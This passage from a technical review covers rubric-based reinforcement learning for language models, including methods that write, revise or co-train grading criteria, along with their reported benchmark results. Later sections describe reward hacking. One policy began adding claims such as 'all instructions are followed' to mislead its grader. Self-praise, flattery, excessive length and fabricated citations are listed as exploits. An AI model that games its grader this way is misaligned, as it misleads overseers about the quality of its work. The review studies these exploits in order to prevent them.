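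To limit double counting, RRD reduces the weight of correlated criteria using a method called whitening. Suppose two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent of both. With equal weights, the correlated pair has 67% of the total weight, and whitening reduces this to 60%. If the two criteria measured the same thing, their fair share would be 50%, so whitening only partly corrects the double counting.

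The argument also depends on each criterion favouring the better response more often than not. The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B is meant to ensure this, but it catches only the faulty criteria that those two responses expose. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model isn't always the better guide, for example where people prefer caution or brevity. They recommend turning the filter off in such cases or comparing several strong models.

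#### An email that should be short

One of their examples shows how splitting can make a rubric neglect what the user asked for. A user asks for the shortest possible email selling website speed optimization to online shops. The initial rubric has seven criteria, one of which limits the email to 100 words.

The final rubric has 30 criteria. It requires an analogy, a case study, statistics, details of the technology, the steps of the service and its effect on mobile users. It no longer includes the word limit, only a vague criterion about efficient language. Two criteria cover search rankings in nearly the same words, although the filter should have removed one of them. An email that met all 30 criteria wouldn't be what the user asked for.

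#### How much the splitting contributes

In their main test, Shen and colleagues measured how often a GPT-4o judge chose the preferred response when given different rubrics. They used 350 response pairs from JudgeBench, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and 10,200 pairs from PPE with preferences from chatbot users.

| Rubrics | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
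| Written without seeing responses | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics that the model wrote without seeing responses made the judge worse than having no rubric. Showing the model the responses added 23.9 points on JudgeBench, which was most of the improvement. RRD with whitened weights added another 6.5 points, about half of which came from the weighting.

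The source of the sample responses mattered more than splitting the rubrics. Unsplit rubrics based on responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 66.8% accuracy on JudgeBench, while the full RRD method reached 62.3% with responses from GPT-4o alone and 60.3% with responses from GPT-4o and a weak model. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and responses from a stronger model may have helped the rubric writer find it, much as reference answers did in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

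The stopping rule made little difference. Accuracy with whitened weights was between 71.4% and 73.3% whether the process stopped after 5, 10, 15 or 20 rejections. With 350 pairs, a range that small could be due to chance.

#### Results in training

Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 everyday prompts. The reward for Qwen3-4B rose by about 150–160% with RRD, compared with 10–20% for other rubrics. This difference mostly reflects headroom, because each method's reward comes from its own rubrics. A policy that starts at 0.3 on a hard rubric can gain 150% by reaching 0.75, while one that starts at 0.8 on an easy rubric can gain at most 25%.

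Results on independent tests are much closer together. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9 before training, 78.6 after training with rubrics from Zhang and colleagues' method, and 82.8 after training with RRD rubrics. On HealthBench Hard, the corresponding scores were 55.9, 58.7 and 61.7. These HealthBench scores can't be on the benchmark's usual scale, since GPT-5, a far stronger model, scored 46.2 at its release, but they can still be used to compare policies graded in the same way.

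In these tests, unsplit rubrics written after seeing responses did about as well as the method of Zhang and colleagues, scoring 79.2 on BiGGen Bench and 59.3 on HealthBench Hard. The original experiments made repeated comparison look better, but they used different policies, different prompts and a different rubric writer.

RRD's criteria may also be too hard for the policy. The splitting rule depends only on how often GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro meet a criterion, and GRPO can learn little from a criterion that a smaller policy almost never meets. *RuACT* avoids this by splitting criteria during training and testing the new ones on the policy's own responses.

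### A test on pairs that mislead judges

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, reproduced RRD from its published description and tested it on RubricBench, a benchmark of 1,147 response pairs chosen so that superficial features often mislead a judge. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 57.6% with RRD, 59.0% with rubrics the judge wrote from the prompt alone, and 83.1% with rubrics written by people.

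RRD did better than the judge's own rubrics on chat prompts (65.3% compared with 54.7%) but worse on science and programming. Sun and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and their reproduction may differ from the original, but the 25-point gap between RRD and human-written rubrics is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The same judge applied both sets of criteria, so most of the difference must come from the content of the criteria.

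Their own method also writes criteria by comparing responses, but the model is shown which response people preferred. The method learns from about 36,600 such pairs and builds a shared bank of 1,024 criteria, from which it selects six for each prompt. Each round focuses on pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly or barely separate. The method also generates new responses that are plausible but slightly worse than the preferred one, and looks for criteria that distinguish them from it.

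This method achieved 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as human-written rubrics. This suggests that comparing close responses works much better when the rubric writer knows which one people prefer, though the two methods differ in many other ways. Human-written rubrics did clearly better on safety prompts, with 92.5% compared with 83.8%. On programming prompts, the bank's criteria sometimes favoured neatly formatted code that didn't work over less tidy code that did, because the bank had many criteria about format and none about whether the response completed the task.

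## Revising criteria while the policy is being trained

A fixed rubric that separates strong responses from one another before training can stop doing so as the policy changes. Several methods therefore use a language model to revise the criteria during training, based on the policy's latest responses. They differ mainly in what triggers a revision and which criteria they keep.

### How a fixed rubric goes stale

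In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded when criteria first saturate. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts from short creative requests, with eight scripts per request. GPT-5.4 wrote 3 to 8 criteria for each request after comparing eight scripts from the untrained policy. Each criterion is scored in whole points up to a maximum, whereas most rubrics use yes-or-no criteria.

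Tian and colleagues then tracked the share of these initial criteria that had given all eight scripts full credit at least once. The share grew throughout training, and faster towards the end. Growth alone is weak evidence of improvement, because a cumulative share can't fall and eight scripts can all earn full credit by luck. However, training used each request only twice. If the policy hadn't changed, the second pass would have added fewer criteria than the first, because many of the easy ones had already been counted. The faster growth late in training therefore suggests that the policy was meeting more of the criteria.

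Usually only part of a rubric saturates. In runs that replaced saturated criteria as they appeared, about 31% of groups triggered a replacement, and 94% of those groups had three or fewer saturated criteria. Rewriting the whole rubric would often have thrown away criteria that still separated the scripts.

### Adding what the rubric missed

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria at every training step, whether or not any have saturated. It works as follows for each prompt:

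1. The method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control policy, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares each pair and writes criteria for differences that the existing rubric misses. Every new criterion must rest on something in one of the two responses.
3. The duplicates are merged, which leaves about eight new criteria.
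4. The grader scores the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The human-written criteria always stay. The new ones last for a single step, and the next comparison starts from an empty list.

o3-mini is also instructed to look for signs that a response is exploiting the rubric. It can assign only positive points, so it has to describe a fault, such as listing too many items, as something to avoid.

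#### A bound on the gradient error

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can push training off course. They assume that an ideal rubric exists and that the actual rubric contains some of its criteria, with the right points. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy. The bound is then

gradient error ≤ G × total points of the missing criteria

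where the gradient error is the distance between the gradients under the ideal and actual rubrics. G measures how sensitive the policy's response probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The total adds up absolute values, so a missing 5-point penalty counts as much as a missing 5-point merit.

Suppose the rubric lacks three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. The error is then at most 10G, and adding the 5-point criterion lowers that limit to 5G.

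The limit falls only if the new criterion belongs in the ideal rubric. If o3-mini adds a 4-point criterion for something that doesn't matter, the three real omissions remain and the rubric also contains a mistake, so by the same reasoning the limit rises to 14G. The theorem therefore supports adding correct criteria, but it can't show that comparing responses will find them.

As with criteria already in the rubric, a missing criterion matters only if responses differ on it.

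#### Results with human-written rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct separately on everyday prompts and on expert science and mathematics prompts. The table shows the win rate of the policies trained on everyday prompts on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares their responses with a reference model's. The last two columns show how the policies trained on expert prompts scored on held-out expert rubrics and their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

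| Training criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Plus OnlineRubrics, original model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
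| Plus OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% and the expert rubric score from 39.2 to 41.5. Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from longer responses, since correcting for length reduces it from 8.6 points to 2.4. Human-written rubrics alone had the same problem, raising the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but leaving the length-controlled one almost unchanged.

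The expert score is better evidence because the held-out rubrics contain only human-written criteria, so responses earn no credit for meeting the ones o3-mini added. Criteria written from single responses, without comparing pairs, still produced 1.7 points of the 2.3-point gain, but they improved AlpacaEval results much less and lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

The new criteria can supply nearly half of the points a rubric awards for merits. In one example, the prompt asks for an economical way to make a particular ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal. The experts' criteria stay in the rubric and are worth 51 points, while the 13 criteria that o3-mini added are worth another 43. Some of the additions are useful, such as explaining how to purify the product. Others are broad, such as being concise, and one largely repeats an expert's criterion about starting from glyoxal.

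### Keeping the criteria that separate responses most

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) limited how many criteria could build up as they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web and write long answers with citations. For most prompts, a model wrote the initial criteria after a web search. These criteria stayed in the rubric throughout training.

At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's responses to a prompt and the search results behind them, then writes more criteria. Some criteria reward useful information that the policy has found and the rubric doesn't yet cover. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations look accurate.

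After grading, the method drops any added criterion on which all responses score the same. Of the remaining additions, it keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation, up to a fixed number.

Ranking by standard deviation favours criteria that split the group evenly. A yes-or-no criterion that four of eight responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for one that a single response meets. If one response in eight invents a source, a criterion that catches this could lose its place to one that checks a trivial formatting difference and splits the group in half. The permanent criteria offer some protection, but only against faults that somebody anticipated.

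Without the added criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. This difference is small compared with the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6 in the final run.

The method doesn't seem to need a much stronger model to write the criteria. The average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model that training started from, wrote the rubrics and did the grading, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did both.

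### Replacing saturated criteria

RARE changes a criterion only when all eight responses in a group receive full credit on it. GPT-5.4 then compares the responses and writes up to three replacements, each worth the same number of points as the criterion it replaces. The grader scores the same eight responses on the replacements before the policy update. The other criteria keep their wording and scores, and the replacements stay in the rubric when the prompt comes up again.

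A criterion on which every response scores zero stays too, because it may describe something the policy still needs to learn. It is just as uninformative for GRPO, but replacing it would lower the standard.

In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had asked for, so the criterion for including them had saturated. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script kept full credit because its final reveal explained the clues. Another scored zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

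#### Rewarding merits or the absence of faults

Tian and colleagues compared replacement criteria that reward a merit with ones that give full credit when a fault is absent and less credit as the fault gets worse. GPT-5.4 scored the final scripts on twelve fixed measures. The results are on a 100-point scale and are averages over four training runs.

| Criteria during training | Score | Replacements that restored spread | Replacements that later saturated |
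|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 | – | – |
| Replacements reward merits | 73.96 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Replacements target faults | 75.80 | 78.2% | 24.5% |

Targeting faults worked best. These criteria award points for avoiding a fault and never subtract any, so the result need not conflict with *RubricHub*, where penalties made training worse. The criteria also allow partial credit, which may make them easier to grade.

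GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the results, so the scores could partly reflect its own biases. As an independent check, five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts. The majority preferred the script from the fault-targeting policy in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed-rubric policy in 13. Gains on two general writing benchmarks were smaller and came from single runs.

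#### How long the new criteria stay useful

A replacement criterion separates the eight scripts it was written for more reliably than later ones. Tian and colleagues followed 940 replacement events and sampled eight new scripts for each at the end of training. The new criteria produced a spread in scores in 43.0% of cases, down from 72.0% at the time GPT-5.4 wrote them.

The criteria that RARE had removed as saturated would often have become useful again. In 33.7% of cases, at least one of the eight fresh scripts fell short of full credit on them. The eight perfect scores that led to their removal had been partly luck, as with any selection based on a noisy measurement. The new criteria were therefore better at separating fresh scripts, but only by about 9 percentage points, much less than their performance on the original scripts suggests. A developer could avoid some premature replacements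 by requiring full credit on two separate visits to a prompt.

#### Two copies from one checkpoint

To isolate the effect of a revision, Tian and colleagues continued training twice from one checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training. Each run lasted 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and the other with a revised rubric. Both used the same data in the same order and started from the same random state.

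The copy trained on the revised rubric did better on all three types of video. Its average lead grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

This is unusually direct evidence that revising criteria can improve a policy, but the rubric was shared by all prompts of one video type rather than specific to each item. GPT-5.4 revised it after reading scripts for at least 12 requests. The experiment tested only one revision per video type, with one pair of copies each. Over full training runs, revising shared rubrics added 1.08 points, while replacing criteria prompt by prompt added 3.82.

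### Training the rubric writer with the policy

In the methods above, the model that writes the criteria never changes. Other methods train it alongside the policy so that it learns which criteria are useful. This requires a reward for rubrics, and the spread of scores alone is a poor one.

*RLCER* is the simplest case because it uses mathematics problems with known answers. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, have one model both solve problems and write criteria for judging the reasoning. A criterion counts only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with getting the right answer. For example, suppose four of eight solutions meet a criterion, and three of those four are correct, compared with one of the other four. The correlation is 0.5, so the criterion counts.

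The rubric writer's reward is the share of its criteria that count, plus a reward for correct formatting. The solver earns one reward for the right answer and another for meeting the criteria that count. When every solution is correct, no criterion can correlate with correctness, so the method can't identify which solution has the best reasoning.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model with RLCER instead of on answers alone raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 34.8% to 37.5%, but lowered its accuracy on a set of medical questions from 38.3% to 36.5%. When Sheng and colleagues removed the writer's reward for useful criteria, accuracy on mathematics was lower than with the full method but higher than with answers alone.

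#### EvoRubrics

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the rubric writer needs a different standard. In EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues use HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. At every step, the policy writes several responses, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a grader scores every response on every rubric. A response's reward is its average score. The writer's reward gives equal weight to four things:

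- how widely the rubric's scores vary across the responses;
- how different its criteria are from one another;
- how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric for that prompt;
- how much the policy's responses improve, by the physicians' rubric, when it revises them with the new rubric as guidance.

On HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B earned 36.6% of the available points after this training, compared with 27.8% after training on the physicians' rubrics themselves. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 42.3% and 38.3%, and all four results come from single runs.

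Oddly, training on model-written rubrics gave better results than training on the physicians' own, even by the physicians' standard. Co-training isn't the whole explanation, because a rubric writer that was never updated also led to better results than the physicians' rubrics, though worse than the full method. Ding and colleagues suggest that a policy learns more easily from rubrics written by the model it is based on. Averaging over several rubrics may also help by cancelling some of the grader's mistakes.

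Removing any of the four rewards made the policy worse. A version that never used the physicians' rubrics still reached 34.0% on HealthBench Hard with Qwen3-4B. But on another medical benchmark it scored only 41.7%, compared with 56.0% for the untrained model and 60.5% for the full method. The physicians' rubrics seem to have mattered most for carrying the gains over to other tests.

#### DynamicRubric

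*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between the two models in rounds. The rubric writer trains on responses from the current policy, and the policy then trains on the updated writer's rubrics. The writer sees the responses before it writes, and part of its reward for each criterion is

share of responses that meet it × share that don't

weighted by the criterion's points. This equals 0.25 when half of the responses meet the criterion, 0.11 when seven of eight do, and zero when all do.

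The formula doesn't account for which half is better. A criterion that favors giving a dose gets the same score as one that favors leaving it out. The writer therefore also has to rank seven separate responses to the same prompt, whose order of quality is already known. It doesn't see these responses while writing the criteria, so it can't tailor the criteria to them.

The ablation measured how well the resulting rubrics predicted preferences on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked lists and 52.7% without the reward for spread. The ranked lists appear to matter less than the argument suggests. One reason may be that a language model already tends to write criteria for merits. Another may be that the accuracy measure favors any criterion that breaks ties. It apparently counts ties as wrong, since an untrained writer scored 36.4% on one set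 of pairs where guessing would give 50%.

A further experiment tested whether the rubric writer needs updating as the policy changes. In the second round, the policy improved more on all four writing benchmarks with an updated rubric writer than with the one from the first round. Training the writer for longer on the original policy's responses sometimes made it worse.

#### RACE

Chen and colleagues switch to training the rubric writer only when saturation persists. Their method, RACE, uses one model as both the policy and the rubric writer. At each step, it calculates the share of groups in which scores are high and nearly equal. When a moving average of this share crosses a threshold, policy training pauses and rubric training begins. Policy training resumes once the rubrics stop improving.

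They introduced this trigger after testing a schedule that switched roles after a fixed number of steps. This trained the writer regularly but didn't keep its rubrics useful. On 100 prompts, the share of groups with no spread stayed between 27% and 32% for the first 800 steps, then rose to 44% by step 1,000.

The rubric writer practises on pairs of responses from groups where the text varied but the scores hardly did. Its reward is

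new score gap ÷ old score gap

limited to between −1 and 1, with any old gap below 0.05 counted as 0.05. Suppose the old rubric scored two responses 0.92 and 0.90. A new rubric that scores them 0.80 and 0.76 earns 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. If it reverses them, it earns −0.8.

This reward treats the old rubric's order as correct, even though the pair was chosen because the old rubric gave the two responses nearly equal scores. If the scores were exactly equal, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better, and the writer earns reward for matching an arbitrary choice.

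The policy still improved, averaging 73.0 on eight benchmarks. The average was 71.3 when Chen and colleagues switched after fixed intervals but kept the rest of the method, and 70.8 when they updated the policy on every group, including those with little spread. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, so these results don't show whether RACE improves open-ended answers.

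### Comparing the methods

| Method | When criteria change | What changes | What limits the change | Key comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Every step | New criteria for one step | Human-written rubric always stays | Expert rubric score 41.5, or 39.2 without new criteria |
| DR Tulu | Every step | New criteria, ranked by spread | Initial criteria always stay | Up to 2 points lower without new criteria |
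| RARE | All eight responses get full credit | Up to three replacements | Other criteria and all point values stay | 75.8, or 72.0 with fixed criteria |
| RLCER | Every step | Rubric writer | Correlation with correct answers | Lower accuracy if the writer earns nothing for useful criteria |
| EvoRubrics | Every step | Rubric writer | Physicians' rubrics | Worse results if the writer never updates |
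| DynamicRubric | Alternating rounds | Rubric writer | Ranked lists of responses | Smaller gains with the previous round's writer |
| RACE | Saturation persists | Rubric writer | Old rubric's order of each pair | 73.0, or 71.3 with fixed intervals |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the methods, because the policies, prompts and tests all differ. A few studies reran a rival method under their own conditions, and the rivals did badly. Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts, where it scored 70.4, compared with the 72.0 they got with fixed criteria. Ding and colleagues reran OnlineRubrics on HealthBench. With Qwen3-8B, it did about as well as the physicians' fixed rubrics, but Qwen3-4B earned only 8.0% of the available points, down from 23.8% before this training. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, RLCER averaged 68.6, compared with 71.0 for fixed rubrics written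 by GPT-4.1.

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than competing ones, and RLCER was designed for problems with known answers. Even so, these results show that revising criteria during training can work less well than keeping them fixed. Any test of these methods should include a run with fixed criteria.

### Which results rest on expert-written rubrics

Only OnlineRubrics and EvoRubrics used expert-written rubrics to guide training. In OnlineRubrics, the experts' criteria are part of the policy's reward, and a model adds to them. In EvoRubrics, the physicians' criteria influence only the rubric writer, and the policy's reward comes entirely from model-written rubrics. Both methods were tested on expert-written criteria for prompts outside the training set.

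Models wrote the training criteria for DR Tulu, RARE, DynamicRubric, RLCER and RACE. DR Tulu's benchmarks, including HealthBench, use criteria that people wrote or checked. Models scored most of the open-ended tests of RARE and DynamicRubric, while RLCER and RACE were tested mainly on questions with known answers.

No expert revised a criterion during training in any of these experiments. The results therefore better support letting a model add to expert-written rubrics, or learn from them, than letting it replace an expert's criteria. RARE's replacement rule would be riskier with expert-written rubrics, since it could remove a saturated safety criterion that still guards against forgetting.

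A cautious version of RARE could keep every expert criterion and add a new one whenever an old one saturates. Nobody has tested this version on expert-written rubrics.

### Measuring progress against a moving target

Scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable, so once the criteria change, the training reward no longer tracks progress and can fall even while the policy improves. The advantages remain meaningful because, within each step, GRPO compares responses that the grader scored on the same criteria.

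Sheng and colleagues observed this in RLCER. As training went on, the solver's reward for meeting the reasoning criteria fell while its accuracy on mathematics rose, because the criteria were becoming harder to meet. When the writer wasn't rewarded for useful criteria, the solver's reward rose, but its final accuracy was lower. Choosing between the two runs by this reward would therefore have meant picking the worse policy. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean better results on their benchmarks.

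Developers need a fixed set of prompts and rubrics that the policy never trains on. The rubric writer mustn't train on it either, or it may learn to write criteria that resemble those in the set. If developers use the set to decide when to stop training or which revisions to accept, they need another untouched set for the final evaluation, because repeatedly making choices based on the first set gradually fits the policy to it.

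Rezaei and colleagues held out 487 everyday prompts and 332 expert prompts with human-written rubrics, and scored the policy on them ten times per pass through the training data. If the training reward falls while the held-out score rises, the criteria have probably become harder. If the reward rises but the held-out score doesn't, the policy may be exploiting the new criteria, or the criteria may be too easy. If both fall, something has gone wrong with the policy itself.

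A held-out rubric doesn't protect against a policy that has learned to exploit the grader. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to grade both the training responses and the held-out ones, so an exploit that worked in training could raise both scores. Using a different grader for the held-out set would be safer.

They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare responses without a rubric. The two versions of OnlineRubrics scored almost the same on the expert rubrics (41.4 and 41.5), but Gemini preferred their responses to the original model's 61.0% and 56.5% of the time. With 332 prompts, the gap between those two rates could be chance, or it could reflect a quality that the experts' criteria don't cover.

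Held-out rubrics eventually saturate too, but saturated criteria can still be used to check what the policy has forgotten. At the end of training, Tian and colleagues graded new scripts on the criteria that RARE had replaced earlier. The scripts still earned 95.7% of the points on average, so the policy had mostly kept the behaviours it was no longer rewarded for.

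## Criteria that separate responses without measuring quality

A criterion discriminates if some responses meet it and others don't. It is valid only if competent experts would judge a response better for meeting it. A criterion can easily discriminate without being valid. Suppose eight answers about treating athlete's foot all earn full marks, and someone adds a criterion that requires at least 400 words, the phrase "evidence-based", or the year a cream was approved. Any of these requirements would probably separate the answers, but meeting it wouldn't help the patient.

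### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO gives a trivial criterion full force when it is the only one that still varies within a group. Suppose the criterion is worth w of the rubric's W points and a share p of the group meets it. A response that meets it scores (w ÷ W)(1 − p) above the mean, and the standard deviation is (w ÷ W)√(p(1 − p)). The advantage is therefore

advantage = (w ÷ W)(1 − p) ÷ [(w ÷ W)√(p(1 − p))] = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

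The criterion's point value cancels out when the advantages are calculated. If two of eight responses meet the criterion, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, whether the criterion is worth 1 point out of 100 or 50 points out of 100.

The same criterion has little influence when responses also differ on one worth many more points. Suppose a 20-point criterion about the correct dose splits the eight responses evenly, and one response in each half also meets a 1-point criterion about length. The standard deviation is about 0.10, so meeting the length criterion raises a response's advantage by 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1. If every response gives the correct dose, the standard deviation falls to 0.0043 and meeting the length criterion raises the advantage by 2.3, which is 23 times as much for the same 1 point.

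*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives a similar effect for models that recommend items, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. An item that one person in 40 named can receive the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case, not a typical outcome.

A single yes-or-no reward can't cause this problem. In a group of eight responses that includes both outcomes, its standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so not dividing by it shrinks advantages by at most a factor of about 3, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates. Rubric scores can have a standard deviation a hundred times smaller.

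One remedy is Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that omits the division (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Each of the two responses above would then get an advantage of 0.0075 if the criterion were worth 1 point and 0.375 if it were worth 50. But a valid criterion worth few points would also lose influence. In the recommendation experiments, dividing within each group improved results for a 2-billion-parameter model.

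*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria when scoring a group. Its analysis shows that an advantage is noisiest under dropout when it depends on a single criterion. If a trivial criterion is the only one that varies within a group, dropout reduces how often it affects the policy but not how strongly. The group has no effect on the policy when that criterion is omitted, and the criterion has its full effect when it is kept.

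### From separation to a better reward

Adding a criterion because it separates strong responses makes sense only if several things are true:

1. Strong responses receive different verdicts on the criterion.
2. The verdicts reflect a difference between the responses, not a grading error.
3. Meeting the criterion makes a response better.
4. The policy can't easily earn the points without making that improvement.
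5. The policy doesn't lose more elsewhere than it gains.

If all five hold, the criterion improves the reward. Comparing scores establishes only the first.

Grading errors alone can produce different verdicts on responses that all meet a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with a panel of stronger models on medical responses. GPT-OSS-120B, their strong training grader, rejected a criterion that the panel accepted in 3.2% of judgments, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 6.8%. If a grader wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that responses meet, the chance of at least one wrong rejection among eight responses that all meet a criterion is 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%. Grading several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but not errors the grader makes every time.

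Some methods measure only how well criteria separate responses and assume that the criteria are valid. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats criteria like exam questions. Each has a difficulty and a discrimination, and the reward is the level of quality that best explains which criteria a response met. The model assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion, so it can't represent a criterion that favours worse ones. If most of a rubric's criteria reward length, the inferred quality will largely measure length. DR Tulu's ranking of added criteria by standard deviation has the same limitation.

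That assumption can fail badly. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics on RubricBench, the set of response pairs chosen to mislead judges. Among pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10, even the best method's rubrics favoured the response that people preferred only 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A criterion can also be valid for existing responses but stop being valid once the policy trains on it. He et al. found that their policy had begun adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the grader. They added two criteria to every rubric to check for such tricks, and report that this solved the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length as typical exploits.

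Finally, even a valid criterion can make responses worse overall if the policy meets it in ways that worsen qualities the rubric doesn't cover, such as accuracy and conciseness in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment.

### Recursive Reward Improvement

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, check which answer a new criterion favours before they use it. In their method, RRI, a language model writes medical tasks and rubrics from reference texts and a general description of HealthBench Professional. It never sees the benchmark's own tasks. Each rubric then goes through the following steps:

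1. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A grader scores both answers. The rubric passes if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20.
4. If it doesn't pass, a model proposes new criteria. A merit is kept only if the honest answer has it and the useless one lacks it. A fault is kept only if the useless answer has it and the honest one doesn't.
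5. The adversary attacks again, and the revision is adopted only if the useless answer does less well against the honest one than before.

Every task enters training after at most two rounds of repair, even if the adversary still succeeds. Repair can rewrite the task as well as the rubric. Another model uses the successful attacks to update the instructions for writing later tasks and rubrics. The policy trains with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

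One task asks for a teaching summary about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. The original rubric gave credit for mentioning that a missed backward displacement is clinically significant. An answer that exploited the rubric scored 1.00, and a better answer scored 0.47. The repair added a criterion requiring the response to report that roughly 30% of such dislocations compress structures in the chest.

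This criterion favours the better answer, but it may still require a needless detail, since a good summary could explain the danger without the percentage. The rule for keeping criteria considers only which of two answers a criterion favours, so it can turn an incidental feature of the honest answer into a requirement. Favouring a good answer over a useless one is also a weak test of a criterion for a nearly saturated rubric, which has to rank good answers.

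#### Gains on HealthBench Professional

The table shows length-adjusted scores out of 100 for two Qwen models. "Generation only" means training on model-written tasks and rubrics with fixed instructions. The version without the adversary still updates those instructions during training.

| Training | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| Generation only | 42.4 | 39.2 |
| RRI without the adversary | 50.6 | – |
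| Full RRI | 53.3 | 51.6 |

RRI scored 10.9 points higher than generation alone with the 9B model and 12.4 points higher with the 27B model. Updating the instructions accounted for 8.2 of the 10.9 points, and the adversary, which attacks rubrics, accounted for the other 2.7. Physicians wrote the test criteria, which makes these results more convincing than a rise in the training reward would be.

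Writing tasks such as discharge summaries contributed about 10.6 points of the 9B model's 10.9-point gain. They made up 142 of the 525 tasks, and the model's score on them rose from 19.9 to 59.0. Its scores on consultation and research tasks each rose by only 0.5 points. Dai and colleagues suggest that model-written rubrics for writing tasks tend to reward a document's standard form, and that repair shifts the reward to its content. The 27B model's gains were spread more evenly.

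The repairs left many rubrics exploitable. In the 9B run, the method repaired 2,796 tasks whose original rubrics the adversary had beaten. The useless answer's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer then led on only 33% of these tasks, and by the required 0.20 on only 22%.

#### What the exploits had in common

Dai and colleagues also collected 12,147 exploits from training on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. Each exploit is a pair of answers written by the policy, not the adversary. One answer scored higher on the rubric, but a model that didn't see the rubric preferred the other. GPT-5.5 then sorted the pairs by cause.

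| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault | 33% | No criterion penalised wrong or unsafe content |
| Ambiguous criterion | 29% | A passing mention earned credit, or the grader rejected equivalent wording |
| Incorrect pair | 17% | The preferred answer wasn't better, so the rubric's ranking was defensible |
| Faulty criterion | 14% | The criterion was wrong, outdated or insisted on one of several defensible choices |
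| Fabricated citation | 6% | The answer invented evidence that the grader couldn't check |
| Missed merit | 1% | The rubric gave no credit for something the task required |

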